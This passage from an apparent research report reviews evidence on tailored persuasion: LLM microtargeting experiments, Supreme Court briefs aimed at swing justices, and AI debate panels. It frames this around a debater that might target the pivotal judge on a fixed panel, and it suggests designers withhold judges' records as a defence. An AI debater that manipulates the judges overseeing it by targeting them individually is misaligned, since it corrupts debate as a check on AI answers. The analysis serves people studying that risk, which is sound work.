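Matching can only use existing messages, whereas a language model can write a new one for each reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an early large test of whether this makes messages more persuasive. The researchers recruited 8,587 people in the United States and asked each for ten personal facts, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, wrote arguments of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

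Some participants read an argument that GPT-4 wrote without any information about them. For others, the model was given between one and nine correct facts about them and told to use the facts without mentioning them. A third group read arguments that the model had tailored to incorrect facts about them. A control group read no argument.

| Argument | Average increase in support (points) |
|---|---|
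| Generic | 6.2 |
| Tailored to correct facts | 4.8 |
| Tailored to incorrect facts | 3.1 |

The generic argument had the largest effect, but its lead over the correctly tailored one was not statistically significant. The reported *P* value implies that correct tailoring changed the effect by between −3.6 and 0.8 points. The estimated effect of tailoring was slightly higher than that of the generic argument on digital privacy, but clearly lower on China (7.3 points versus 11.9). Giving the model more facts did not help, and no particular fact was more useful than the others.

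Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have held inaccurate or stereotyped ideas about what different groups believe. If the second explanation is right, a better model, or one with better information about the reader, might tailor messages more successfully.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. Every participant received arguments against their existing position. The researchers compared a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case, and a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. The effects were mostly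 between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The experiments could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so a smaller gain remains possible.

Argyle and colleagues also converted GPT-4's messages into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. Generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters. When the researchers summarised each message's main argument in one sentence and plotted the summaries instead, the clusters largely overlapped. In tailoring the messages, GPT-4 had changed the presentation much more than the main argument.

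This may explain part of the disappointing result, and it limits how far the result applies to the car debate. In that debate, the replies about carers and shop trade differed in their arguments, not just their tone. An experiment in which tailoring hardly changes the argument is a poor test of how much a debater gains from finding the objection that matters to Lena.

### Personal data in conversation

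A conversation gives a model more opportunities to use the information it has. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. The next-best instruction improved on the simple one by only 1.4 points, and some psychological techniques, such as recasting the argument in terms of moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

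The researchers tested three ways of using personal data to tailor messages. They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's explanation of it, into the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations that included these answers and nine other facts, such as age and party. They also trained a separate model, called a reward model, to use all this information when choosing between possible replies. Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any study added more than one point.

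The reward model is the closest parallel to a debater that selects arguments by past verdicts. It was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. Even without personal data, this added 2.3 points for open-source models. It added only 0.6 for commercial models, which had already undergone extensive training. The researchers suggest that those models produced more similar replies, so there was less to choose from. When the selection also uses personal data, it is best-of-N aimed at one person. The small gain from adding that data is some of the best evidence against a large advantage from tailoring.

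Experiments based on conversation may understate the value of personal data in debates, though. People reveal their objections as they talk, so a model without a profile can still adapt to them. Debate judges usually stay silent until they vote, so a debater that starts with no information about Lena won't learn about her during the debate.

Persuasion seems to have come mainly from information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change. If that relationship is causal, the whole gain from using personal data equaled the effect of about one and a half extra claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

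*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that quantity of information matters. In one study, AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Debaters who then practised against the AI still trailed it by about four points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, its lead over those debaters disappeared.

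AI debates usually limit statement length too, so a sentence about Lena's father takes the place of one that might have persuaded the whole panel.

Of the people who first opposed the position the AI defended, 48% supported it after the conversation. Some of them may have held their view only weakly, and nobody argued the other side. Even so, a judge's leaning before a debate may be a poor guide to how firmly they hold it, and Omar may be a more realistic target than his initial position suggests.

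The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* support the same conclusion. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that pro-Trump systems moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris systems did the reverse. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), just as debate judges know that both sides will try to persuade them.

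### A debate in which one side has personal data

The most striking evidence that personal data aids persuasion comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people in the United States debated either another person or GPT-4. Participants argued an assigned side for about ten minutes, through opening statements, rebuttals and conclusions. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

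People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 82% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than people who debated a human without that data. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents who received the same data did not become significantly more persuasive.

The 82% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal data. Dividing 1.82 by 1.21, the odds ratio for GPT-4 without the data, suggests that the data raised the odds by about 50%. If the estimates for the two conditions were about equally precise, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to a little over 100%. A 50% increase in the odds would turn an even chance into a 60% chance, which is far more than any large study of written messages or conversations would predict.

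The participants in this experiment were also debaters, not judges. They wrote arguments for one side, and GPT-4 could respond to what they wrote. A judge who reads both sides and writes nothing gives a debater less information for tailoring its arguments.

### Why the results differ

The main experiments with language models fit together better than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Participants | AI system | Persuasive effect | Additional effect of personal data |
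|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | GPT-4 | 6.2 points with a generic message | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | GPT-4 | About 2.5 to 4 points | No clear effect |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | 19 models | 8.3 points with a simple instruction | 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | 820 | GPT-4 | 21% higher odds than a human opponent, not significant | About 50% higher odds |

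A true gain of about 0.4 points would be consistent with the first three rows, because the two smaller studies in those rows could not have detected it. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the outlier, but it had only about 150 debates in most conditions, so its estimate is imprecise. Experiments of that size also tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

The apparent gain from tailoring a message can depend on what it is compared with. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that adverts matched to a reader's personality were consistently more persuasive across four studies. It estimates that a perfect match would persuade about 2.5% more people than an average mismatch, and that going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11% more. The larger figure greatly overstates what a debater could gain, because a debater would never deliberately choose the worst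 match.

Those studies also measured how persuasive people found the advert, not whether it changed their opinion. People's ratings of a message may not match its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion and physiological signals, cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust in it without consistently changing their donations. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, readers were slightly more likely to think that a correctly tailored message would persuade someone like themselves, but it persuaded them no more than the generic one did.

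The kind of information also matters. Tappin and colleagues measured how people in each group responded to each message, and found a large gain from tailoring. GPT-4 had to guess from facts such as age and religion, and its tailored messages produced no gain. This difference in information probably explains more of the gap in results than the choice between writing and matching messages does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that personal data can only add to a persuader's options, since the persuader can still send the generic message. A tailored message that does worse therefore shows that the data was used poorly, not that it had no value. The survey concludes that researchers should ask which method of tailoring works best, and by how much.

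Tailoring also has less room to improve on a strong generic message. Tappin and colleagues chose from a fixed set of messages, some of which suited one group much better than another. A language model can put several good arguments into one general message, and each reader can respond to the one that suits them. A debater could do the same by answering Ruth's, Lena's and Omar's main concerns in turn, if the length limit allows.

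### The estimate in 2026

Newer work has not produced evidence for a much larger gain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, too few for a pooled estimate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as divided and notes that large studies find little benefit over a strong generic instruction.

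The best current estimate of what a language model gains by tailoring messages with ordinary personal data is therefore the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, about 5% of the total persuasive effect. The 70% gain from matching is a more relevant upper figure for a persuader that has measured how its audience responds, although it comes from one experiment and depended heavily on the issue.

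On the panel with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a passage that moves only the middle judge has to move that judge 1.44 times as far as the best general passage to be worth using, which is a gain of 44%. The 70% gain is well above that threshold, but the 5% gain is far below it.

A passage tailored to one judge will usually affect the others too. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to incorrect facts worked about half as well as generic ones. If a passage written for Lena works half as well on Ruth and Omar as the general passage, it has to move her 1.22 times as far to be worth using. If it moves her only 5% further, it has to work at least 89% as well on the other two. On present evidence, a debater that knows only its judges' age, occupation and politics should usually make the best general case.

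A debater that trains for thousands of rounds against the same panel, however, can learn from each judge's votes, as Tappin and colleagues learned from their first-stage participants. This may not help much, since the personalised reward model also learned from measured changes of opinion and gained less than one point. But that model learned from thousands of different people and never had a long record of any one of them. None of these experiments tests how much more a persuader could learn from such a record.

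If tailoring does help, warning the judges may not be enough to counter it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political adverts matched to their personality, some with a pop-up warning. Across three studies, the matched adverts kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning. A designer would do better to withhold the judges' identities and voting records from the debaters, or to change the panel often enough that the records help little.

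## Court records: advocates before a known swing justice

Lawyers who regularly argue before the US Supreme Court have the kind of information that a debater could gather about a fixed panel of judges. The Court's nine justices decide cases by majority vote, their votes are public, and they often sit together for years. Each side files written arguments, called briefs, that all the justices can read, and then usually has about 30 minutes to argue in person and answer questions.

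The Court differs from a debate panel in some ways. The justices discuss each case in private, take a preliminary vote and exchange draft opinions, so they know how their colleagues are voting before they commit themselves. Justice William Brennan's papers suggest that votes change during this process in nearly one case in five. The majority's reasoning can also bind lower courts, so the justices consider more than which side should win.

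Single votes decide fewer cases than the Court's reputation suggests. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, analysed 8,771 cases since the Second World War. The justices were unanimous in 38% of them and split by the narrowest possible margin in 18.5%. Only 10.6% of individual votes were pivotal, which is much closer to the 11% that the earlier voting models gave for nine judges with a shared tendency than to the 27% for independent, evenly divided votes. But lawyers can often tell in advance which cases will be close, and targeting the swing justice could help in those cases.

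### Writing for Justice Kennedy

Anthony Kennedy, who served on the Court from 1988 to 2018, was its best-known swing justice. The appellate lawyers Feuer and Mathieson (2018) write in *Briefing in the US Supreme Court post-Kennedy* that for more than a decade, advocates in polarising cases designed their arguments to appeal to him above all. Epstein and Jacobi give the example of *Boumediene v. Bush*, which concerned whether federal courts could hear cases brought by detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The lawyer Kathleen Sullivan called the briefs "love letters to Justice Kennedy", and the reporter Linda Greenhouse noticed that both sides concentrated on him at oral argument. Kennedy wrote the opinion for the five-justice majority.

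Accounts like these come from people who already knew whom to watch, in cases that attracted unusual attention. Hazelton and Hinkle's *Persuading the Supreme Court* offers broader evidence, drawn from more than 25,000 briefs filed between 1984 and 2015 and interviews with lawyers and former Court staff. *When the Courtiers Return to the Marble Palace* (Shieh, Szmer and Bird, 2025) summarises two of the book's findings. Larger and more experienced legal teams include more citations aimed at the median justice, but briefs influence the wording of the majority opinion more than they influence who wins. Experienced advocates therefore seem to target the median, but part of their reward may be a more favourable opinion, which would not benefit a debater rewarded only for the verdict.

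Feldman (2026), in *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?*, used a newer method that looks for targeting in the language of briefs. He examined 44 briefs from a case about the president's power to impose tariffs. He built a profile of each justice's characteristic themes and phrases, cut each brief into equal-length segments, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each segment resembled each profile. Cosine similarity is high when two texts use the same words and phrases in similar proportions. Feldman then compared the resulting pattern with a benchmark in which lawyers concentrate on the justices nearest the Court's ideological centre.

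A similarity score can show whose language a brief resembles, but the resemblance may not come from targeting. A lawyer who relies on a justice's past opinion about emergency powers will borrow some of its vocabulary whether or not that justice's vote is in doubt. Feldman does not claim that targeting determines votes, and a similarity score could not establish that it does.

Citations are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *The biggest names on the briefs*, Feldman counted the pages that cited each justice's opinions in 191 briefs from the Court's 2024 term. Chief Justice John Roberts was cited most, on 437 pages, followed by Antonin Scalia, on 387. The Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government, cited Scalia most, on 80 pages, compared with about 60 for Roberts. Scalia had been dead for nearly a decade, so the government was not trying to win his vote. Several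 members of the current majority like his method of reading statutes, and citing him is a way to address all of them.

### Finding the swing justice

How much attention the median justice deserves depends on the other eight. In the 2006 term, Kennedy was in the majority in 64 of the 66 cases he took part in, including all 24 that were decided 5 to 4. Hugo Black was the median in the 1965 term, but he was in the majority in only five of that term's ten 5-to-4 cases. Epstein and Jacobi attribute the contrast to Kennedy being far from his nearest colleagues while Black had several close to him. Kennedy's position resembles that of the median judge in the earlier panel of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and Black's resembles that of the median in the panel of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

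Epstein and Jacobi advise lawyers to write for the median justice if that justice is isolated, since they have little choice. If the centre is crowded, lawyers can make a broader case and try for several possible majorities. In 1991, for example, six conservative justices could easily have formed a majority without the median, David Souter.

Kennedy was the natural target because lawyers could not count on his vote in advance. He was on the winning side in all 24 close cases, but his vote was no more decisive than those of the other justices in the majority, since a 5 to 4 decision depends on all five winning votes.

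The median can also change with the subject. Lauderdale and Clark studied 4,186 non-unanimous decisions from 1953 to 2006. For each case, they ordered the justices from left to right by their votes in other cases, giving more weight to cases on similar subjects and from around the same time. Each of the 29 justices was the estimated median at least once. When Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor served together, O'Connor was more often the median on privacy, criminal procedure and civil rights, and Kennedy on economic activity and federal taxation. Even Scalia, usually well to the right, was the median in 25 cases, 15 of them on criminal procedure.

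These changes matter more for choosing a target than for predicting votes. A single left-to-right ordering, with the best dividing line for each case, fits about 91% of the votes in Lauderdale and Clark's data. Letting the order vary by subject and time raises this to 93%. But a small change in the order can put a different justice in the middle. In 2012, many commentators expected Kennedy to decide the challenge to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. But Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold it, and Kennedy was one of the four dissenters.

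The median justice does not always cast the pivotal vote. Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth reviewed hundreds of decisions from 1953 to 2009 and found that another justice cast the swing vote in a substantial number of cases, according to a news account (Segelken 2013). Clark and colleagues note that seven different five-justice majorities formed in civil rights cases during one period of the Roberts Court when its membership did not change. Only two would have been possible if the justices had kept the same order from left to right.

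The current Court has no clear successor to Kennedy. Neal Devins, a law professor, blames party polarisation and the conservative legal movement. His *Why You Cannot Find a Swing Justice When You Really Need One* (2025) dates the alignment of party and ideology on the Court to 2010. Six of the nine justices are now conservatives, so a side that starts with the three liberals must win over at least two more. Feldman, writing for the legal news site Above the Law, examined 104 decisions since 2020 with votes of 5 to 4 or 6 to 3 and counted how often each conservative joined a majority that included at least two liberals. Roberts did so 31 times, Brett Kavanaugh 30 and Amy Coney Barrett 22. Many of those votes were not pivotal, because a 6 to 3 majority can lose one vote and still win.

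The article also reports that the subject of a case predicted whether Barrett would cross over with 78.9% accuracy, Kavanaugh with 71.1% and Roberts with 70.2%. Predicting that none of them would ever cross over gives almost the same figures. Barrett, for instance, did not cross over in 82 of the 104 cases, or 78.8%. On this evidence, broad subject categories do little to identify the swing justice in a particular case. A debater with a fixed AI panel might likewise need a forecast for each question rather than one permanent target.

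### What it is worth to know a justice personally

A small group of lawyers know a justice much better than they could from voting records, because they once worked as that justice's law clerks. Clerks are usually recent graduates who spend about a year reading briefs, discussing cases and drafting opinions. Some later argue before the justice they worked for, and law firms pay heavily to recruit them.

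Fox Business' *Supreme Court clerks see $400G bonuses from elite law firms* reports the main result of a study of former clerks by the political scientists Black and Owens. A lawyer who had clerked for a justice had about a 73% chance of winning that justice's vote, compared with 57% for a lawyer who had not. This 16-point gain is far larger than any in the experiments with tailored messages. Former clerks were also 14 points more likely to win their own justice's vote than lawyers who had clerked for another justice. Black and Owens found no significant advantage with the rest of the Court, as one would expect if knowledge of one judge helps only with that judge.

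Shieh and colleagues found a broader advantage in justices' votes from the 1993 to 2014 terms, after controlling for factors including lawyers' law school, honours, experience and type of employer. The table shows their estimates of how much a lawyer's background changed the chance that a justice voted for the petitioner. The petitioner asks the Court to overturn a lower court's ruling, and the respondent defends it.

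| Lawyer's background | Rise when the lawyer argues for the petitioner | Fall when the lawyer argues for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Clerked for the justice casting the vote | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| Clerked for a different justice | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Clerked only for a federal appeals court | 2.7% | 14.5% |

The figures appear to be relative changes, since that would fit the paper's statistical coefficients if a justice typically has about a 65% chance of voting for the petitioner. The 12% rise would then be about eight percentage points, half of Black and Owens's estimate. The advantage over someone who clerked for a different justice would be about five points for petitioners and three for respondents, rather than 14.

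Both studies find that former clerks do best with their own justice, but they differ on how large the advantage is and whether it extends to the other justices. Shieh and colleagues attribute the wider advantage to a general understanding of how appeals work. The last row of the table gives this explanation some support, because the lawyers in that row had never worked for any of the justices. But it is odd that the same experience would help a respondent about five times as much as a petitioner. That imbalance suggests that chance or unmeasured differences between cases also affect the estimates.

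The method may also overstate the certainty of the wider advantage. It accounts for correlation between one justice's votes in different cases, but not between the nine justices' votes in the same case. A lawyer with a strong case may win most of those nine votes, and the analysis then treats them as more independent than they are.

Former clerks' advantage with the justice they clerked for is less vulnerable to this problem. A strong case should help a former Kennedy clerk with all nine justices, so the strength of the case cannot easily explain why the clerk does better with Kennedy than with the others. Former clerks may still take cases that suit their old employer, or clients may hire them for such cases.

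If personal connections do win votes, the reason may be knowledge, trust or friendship. Stephen Gillers, an expert on legal ethics, says law firms that hire former clerks are buying inside information about how individual justices think. But a justice may also trust a former clerk's account of the law, or simply like them, and many justices treat their former clerks almost as family. An AI debater could learn how a judge thinks from thousands of past votes, but it would not have the friendship and might not have the trust. Comparing recent clerks with those who left long ago could help separate these explanations, since information about a justice's thinking should go out of date before a friendship ends. The Court bars former employees from working on pending cases for two years, which Gillers says is meant to reduce the value of what they know.

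The 16-point figure is better treated as an upper estimate of what a debater could gain by learning about one judge. It includes every benefit of a year of working together, and the later study suggests the true advantage may be much smaller.

### Is a pivotal justice harder to persuade?

Clark and colleagues found that justices vote more ideologically when their votes are pivotal. They scored each justice's ideology from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), using newspaper editorials published around the time of nomination. A justice at 1 was about 30 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than a justice at 0 when the vote was not pivotal, and 58 points more likely when it was.

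Most of that difference arises because close cases tend to divide liberals from conservatives. To allow for this, the researchers compared each justice's pivotal and non-pivotal votes in close cases on similar issues while the Court's membership stayed the same. The extra gap fell to 6.4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is barely statistically significant.

They also ran two checks. In the first, they repeatedly chose at random which votes in each case to label as pivotal. The extra gap averaged about zero and was rarely as large as the gap for the votes that were actually pivotal. In the second, they assumed that the Court needed a two-thirds majority to overturn a ruling, which would have made different votes pivotal, and found no such effect.

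The effect appeared mainly when a justice's vote mattered for setting a precedent, a rule that courts must follow in later cases. When only the result of the case was at stake, ideology predicted pivotal votes no better than usual. Clark and colleagues suggest that justices balance what they believe current law requires against how they want the law to develop. A justice would then have reason to depart from current law only if their vote could change the outcome.

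If this explanation is right, a pivotal justice may be harder to persuade with arguments about what the law currently requires, and easier to persuade with arguments about how the ruling would affect future cases. The finding is therefore as much a reason to change the argument as to stop targeting that justice.

It also gives little evidence about the swing justice in particular. The pivotal votes include those of the most committed members of each narrow majority, and a general shift towards ideology would not strongly push a justice near the centre either way. Someone in Lena's position would lack both conditions that seem to produce the effect, because judges on a debate panel vote without knowing how the others will vote, and their verdict sets no precedent.

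There is some evidence that arguments and outside pressure influence the justices in the middle. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes Enns and Wohlfarth's findings that the Solicitor General can move the median justice's vote and that public opinion helps predict the pivotal vote, even when someone other than the median casts it. The quality of an argument also seems to matter. Justice Harry Blackmun privately graded the lawyers who appeared before him, and Shieh and colleagues cite research showing that the other justices were more likely to vote for lawyers he graded higher. Shieh and colleagues also cite research that found justices were more likely to abandon their initial position after a better oral argument.

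Blackmun's grades suggest that a good argument impresses several justices at once, which favours a general argument over one targeted at a single justice. But a lawyer with the law on their side also tends to sound more convincing, so part of the relationship between grades and votes may reflect the strength of the case.

### Why court records cannot isolate the effect of targeting

Nobody assigns cases, lawyers or arguments at random. By custom, the Court hears a case if four justices want to, and clients choose their own lawyers. Clients might have hired Kennedy's former clerks when their case already appealed to him, which would make the clerks seem more persuasive than they were, or when he looked likely to vote against the client, which would make the clerks seem less persuasive. Statistical controls can adjust for ideology, experience and the type of case, but not for what the client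 privately expected.

Another difficulty is that both sides often aim at the same justice, as they did in *Boumediene*, so their efforts may cancel out. It doesn't help to compare lawyers who target the median justice with lawyers who don't, because Hazelton and Hinkle found that larger and more experienced teams target the median more. Those teams might have won more votes with any kind of brief.

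Above all, court records don't show how a justice would have responded to the best brief written for the whole Court, so researchers can't compare a tailored brief with the best general one, as the stronger tests of tailored messages do. When a justice leaves suddenly after the briefs are filed, the arguments reach a different panel from the one they were written for. This provides a rough substitute, but it happens too rarely to give a reliable estimate. With AI judges, a researcher could give one debater the panel's voting records, withhold them from another, and put the same question to the panel many times.

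## Experiments with panels that judge AI debates

Carro and colleagues ran part of such an experiment. They showed the same debates to pairs of AI panels that differed only in what one judge believed beforehand, and collected verdicts from 507 human judges. The debaters never learned what any judge believed, so the results show how much one judge's vote matters but not how much a debater could gain by targeting that judge.

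### Human judges, alone and in threes

The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. In one debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One said the government had banned them, and the other said it had only funded research and then lost interest. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

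Before reading anything, the judges said whether they thought anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Those who wrongly thought no one had were more likely to favour the wrong side of the debate. On each topic, the judges were split about evenly between the correct general belief and a mistaken one.

Among 92 people who judged alone, accuracy on the debated question rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges with a mistaken general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those with a correct one. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not improve.

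Carro and colleagues then worked out how panels would have voted. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes the judges had cast before any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% after.

The panels therefore gained 19.4 percentage points, although the average judge in them gained 13. The earlier voting formula accounts for the difference. When three independent judges are close to evenly divided, each has a pivot probability of about 0.5, so raising every judge's chance of a correct vote by 13 points should add 3 × 0.5 × 13, or 19.5 points, to the chance of a correct majority. With only 72 panels, the measured gain could easily be off by ten points, so the close match is partly luck. But the result shows that majority rule can also magnify the effect of a general argument that moves the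 whole panel.

Judges who were less confident before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than the others, depending on the cutoff Carro and colleagues used to separate the two groups. The log-odds model predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What one seat is worth

Carro and colleagues made the AI panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave each copy a correct or mistaken general belief in its instructions. Two versions of a panel judged every debate, and they differed in just one judge's belief. One version of the three-judge panel had two judges with the correct belief and one with the mistaken belief, and the other version had the reverse. The seven-judge panels were split 4 to 3 and 3 to 4 in the same way.

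The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct after the debate, which is also how often the debater with the true answer won.

| Panel and voting rule | Most judges hold the correct belief | Most judges hold the mistaken belief | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | 95.5% | 12.1% | 83 |
| Seven judges, majority vote | 91.9% | 20.7% | 71 |
| Three judges, votes weighted by confidence | 95.5% | 15.2% | 80 |
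| Seven judges, votes weighted by confidence | 81.3% | 42.9% | 38 |

Changing one judge's belief on a panel of three raised the truthful debater's chance of winning from 12% to 95%. The debates did not reduce this dependence on one judge, since the same comparison gave a gap of 77 percentage points before the debate and 83 after it.

The measured gap of 83 points is roughly what the pivot formula predicts. When copies of the model judged alone, they were right after the debate 93% of the time if they had the correct belief and 8% of the time if they had the mistaken one. Two judges with opposite beliefs therefore disagree 86% of the time. Changing the third judge's belief changes its chance of voting correctly by 85 points, and 86% of 85 is about 74 points. In another set of panels, the judges kept more closely to their assigned beliefs, which would give 87 points, so the measured gap lies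 between the two predictions.

The middle seat also remained very valuable on the panel of seven. Unlike the earlier nine-judge panel, this one had only one undecided judge. The other six were firmly split 3 to 3, so the seventh usually decided the verdict.

However, a debater has to use arguments and cannot rewrite the judge's instructions. The 83-point effect was so large because the pivot probability was high and one judge's vote almost completely reversed. Three rounds of debate changed single judges far less, making those with the correct belief two points more accurate and those with the mistaken belief five points less accurate. These are net changes, so the two debaters' arguments may have had larger effects that partly cancelled out. A passage that moved the middle judge by five points would change the debater's chance of winning by about four points.

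The gap would also be much smaller on a human panel. After the debate, people with the correct general belief were 26 points more accurate than people with the mistaken one, while the gap for the AI judges was 85 points. If human judges vote independently, and two members of a panel of three hold opposite beliefs, replacing the third with a person of the opposite belief would change the panel's accuracy by about 13 points. A model instructed to hold a belief seems to be a poor substitute for a person who only leans towards it.

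Carro and colleagues also had some AI panels discuss the debate and required them to agree on a verdict. Panels of three that began with a correct majority reached the right verdict 82% of the time, compared with 8% for those that began with a mistaken majority. During the discussion, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Winning over the middle judge may therefore still help a debater when a majority isn't enough, because the remaining judge may then change sides too.

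### How far judges move

The judges in that experiment knew little about the topics. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with stronger views: 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether claims about the disease were true, and the judges could question them.

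Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Judges with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debates and sceptics in 28%, close to the 25% among Carro and colleagues' single judges. Strong general views therefore did not make these people noticeably less likely to change their answers. But many judges may have had strong views on COVID-19 in general and no firm opinion on the specific claim being debated, such as whether homemade masks filter as well as surgical ones.

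Confidence in the specific answer was more informative. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. The percentages for the low-confidence group could come from as few as 30 debates, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a debater forecasting Omar's vote would probably learn more from how sure he is about this ban than from his general view of cars.

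Rahman and colleagues also found that mainstream judges moved from the right answer to the wrong one in 23% of sessions when one AI adviser argued alone, but in 9% of debates. The persuasive chatbots in the earlier experiments had no opponent, so those results probably overstate what a debater can achieve.

AI judges vary more in how much arguments sway them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges (some the same model with different reasoning settings) chose the winning side. Each of the four argued a randomly assigned side, so it should have won half its cases if argument quality made no difference.

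Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more persuasive one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. This advantage is much larger than any large experiment has found from tailoring, although it comes from comparing two different models rather than two arguments from the same model. A debater may gain more from better general arguments than from facts about its judges.

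A judge that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest persuadability scores. But it reversed 58% of its verdicts when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, and it abandoned its original answer in 82% of trials when it read only an argument for the other side. A debater might classify this judge as undecided because its votes split almost evenly, then find that a better argument makes little difference when the opponent has also spoken.

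An AI judge's leanings are easy to measure. Without reading any arguments, the models gave their most common answer to a case 71% to 97% of the time, so asking each judge the same question repeatedly would give a reasonable forecast.

A debater can't tell from a judge's initial leaning how the judge will respond to a debate. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same mistaken beliefs and the same debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 17 points, while GPT-5.2's fell by 11. A debater defending the true answer before both judges would do much better to focus on Gemini, but it could learn this only from records of how their votes changed.

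### When the judges are copies of one model

A panel of copies of one model with the same instructions may have no swing judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers, sampled several verdicts from each model, and measured the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0 means the verdicts go wrong independently, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 family.

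More votes improved accuracy very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% of the time with a majority vote of five.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how correlation affects a panel's error. It implies that *K* judges with an error correlation of *ρ* are worth about

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Nine copies are worth 1.4 independent judges if the correlation is 0.66, and 1.03 if it is 0.97. Such a panel behaves almost like one judge.

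Correlation between judges reduces the pivot probability just as much. For a panel of three judges who are each right half the time, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted gives a pivot probability of 0.5 × (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. The probability is 0.5 when the judges are independent, 0.17 when the correlation is 0.66, and 0.015 when it is 0.97.

These correlations come from copies of one model that had identical instructions and were comparing two answers, not judging debates. Carro and colleagues' judges were also copies of one model, but their different instructions divided them so sharply that one judge usually decided the verdict.

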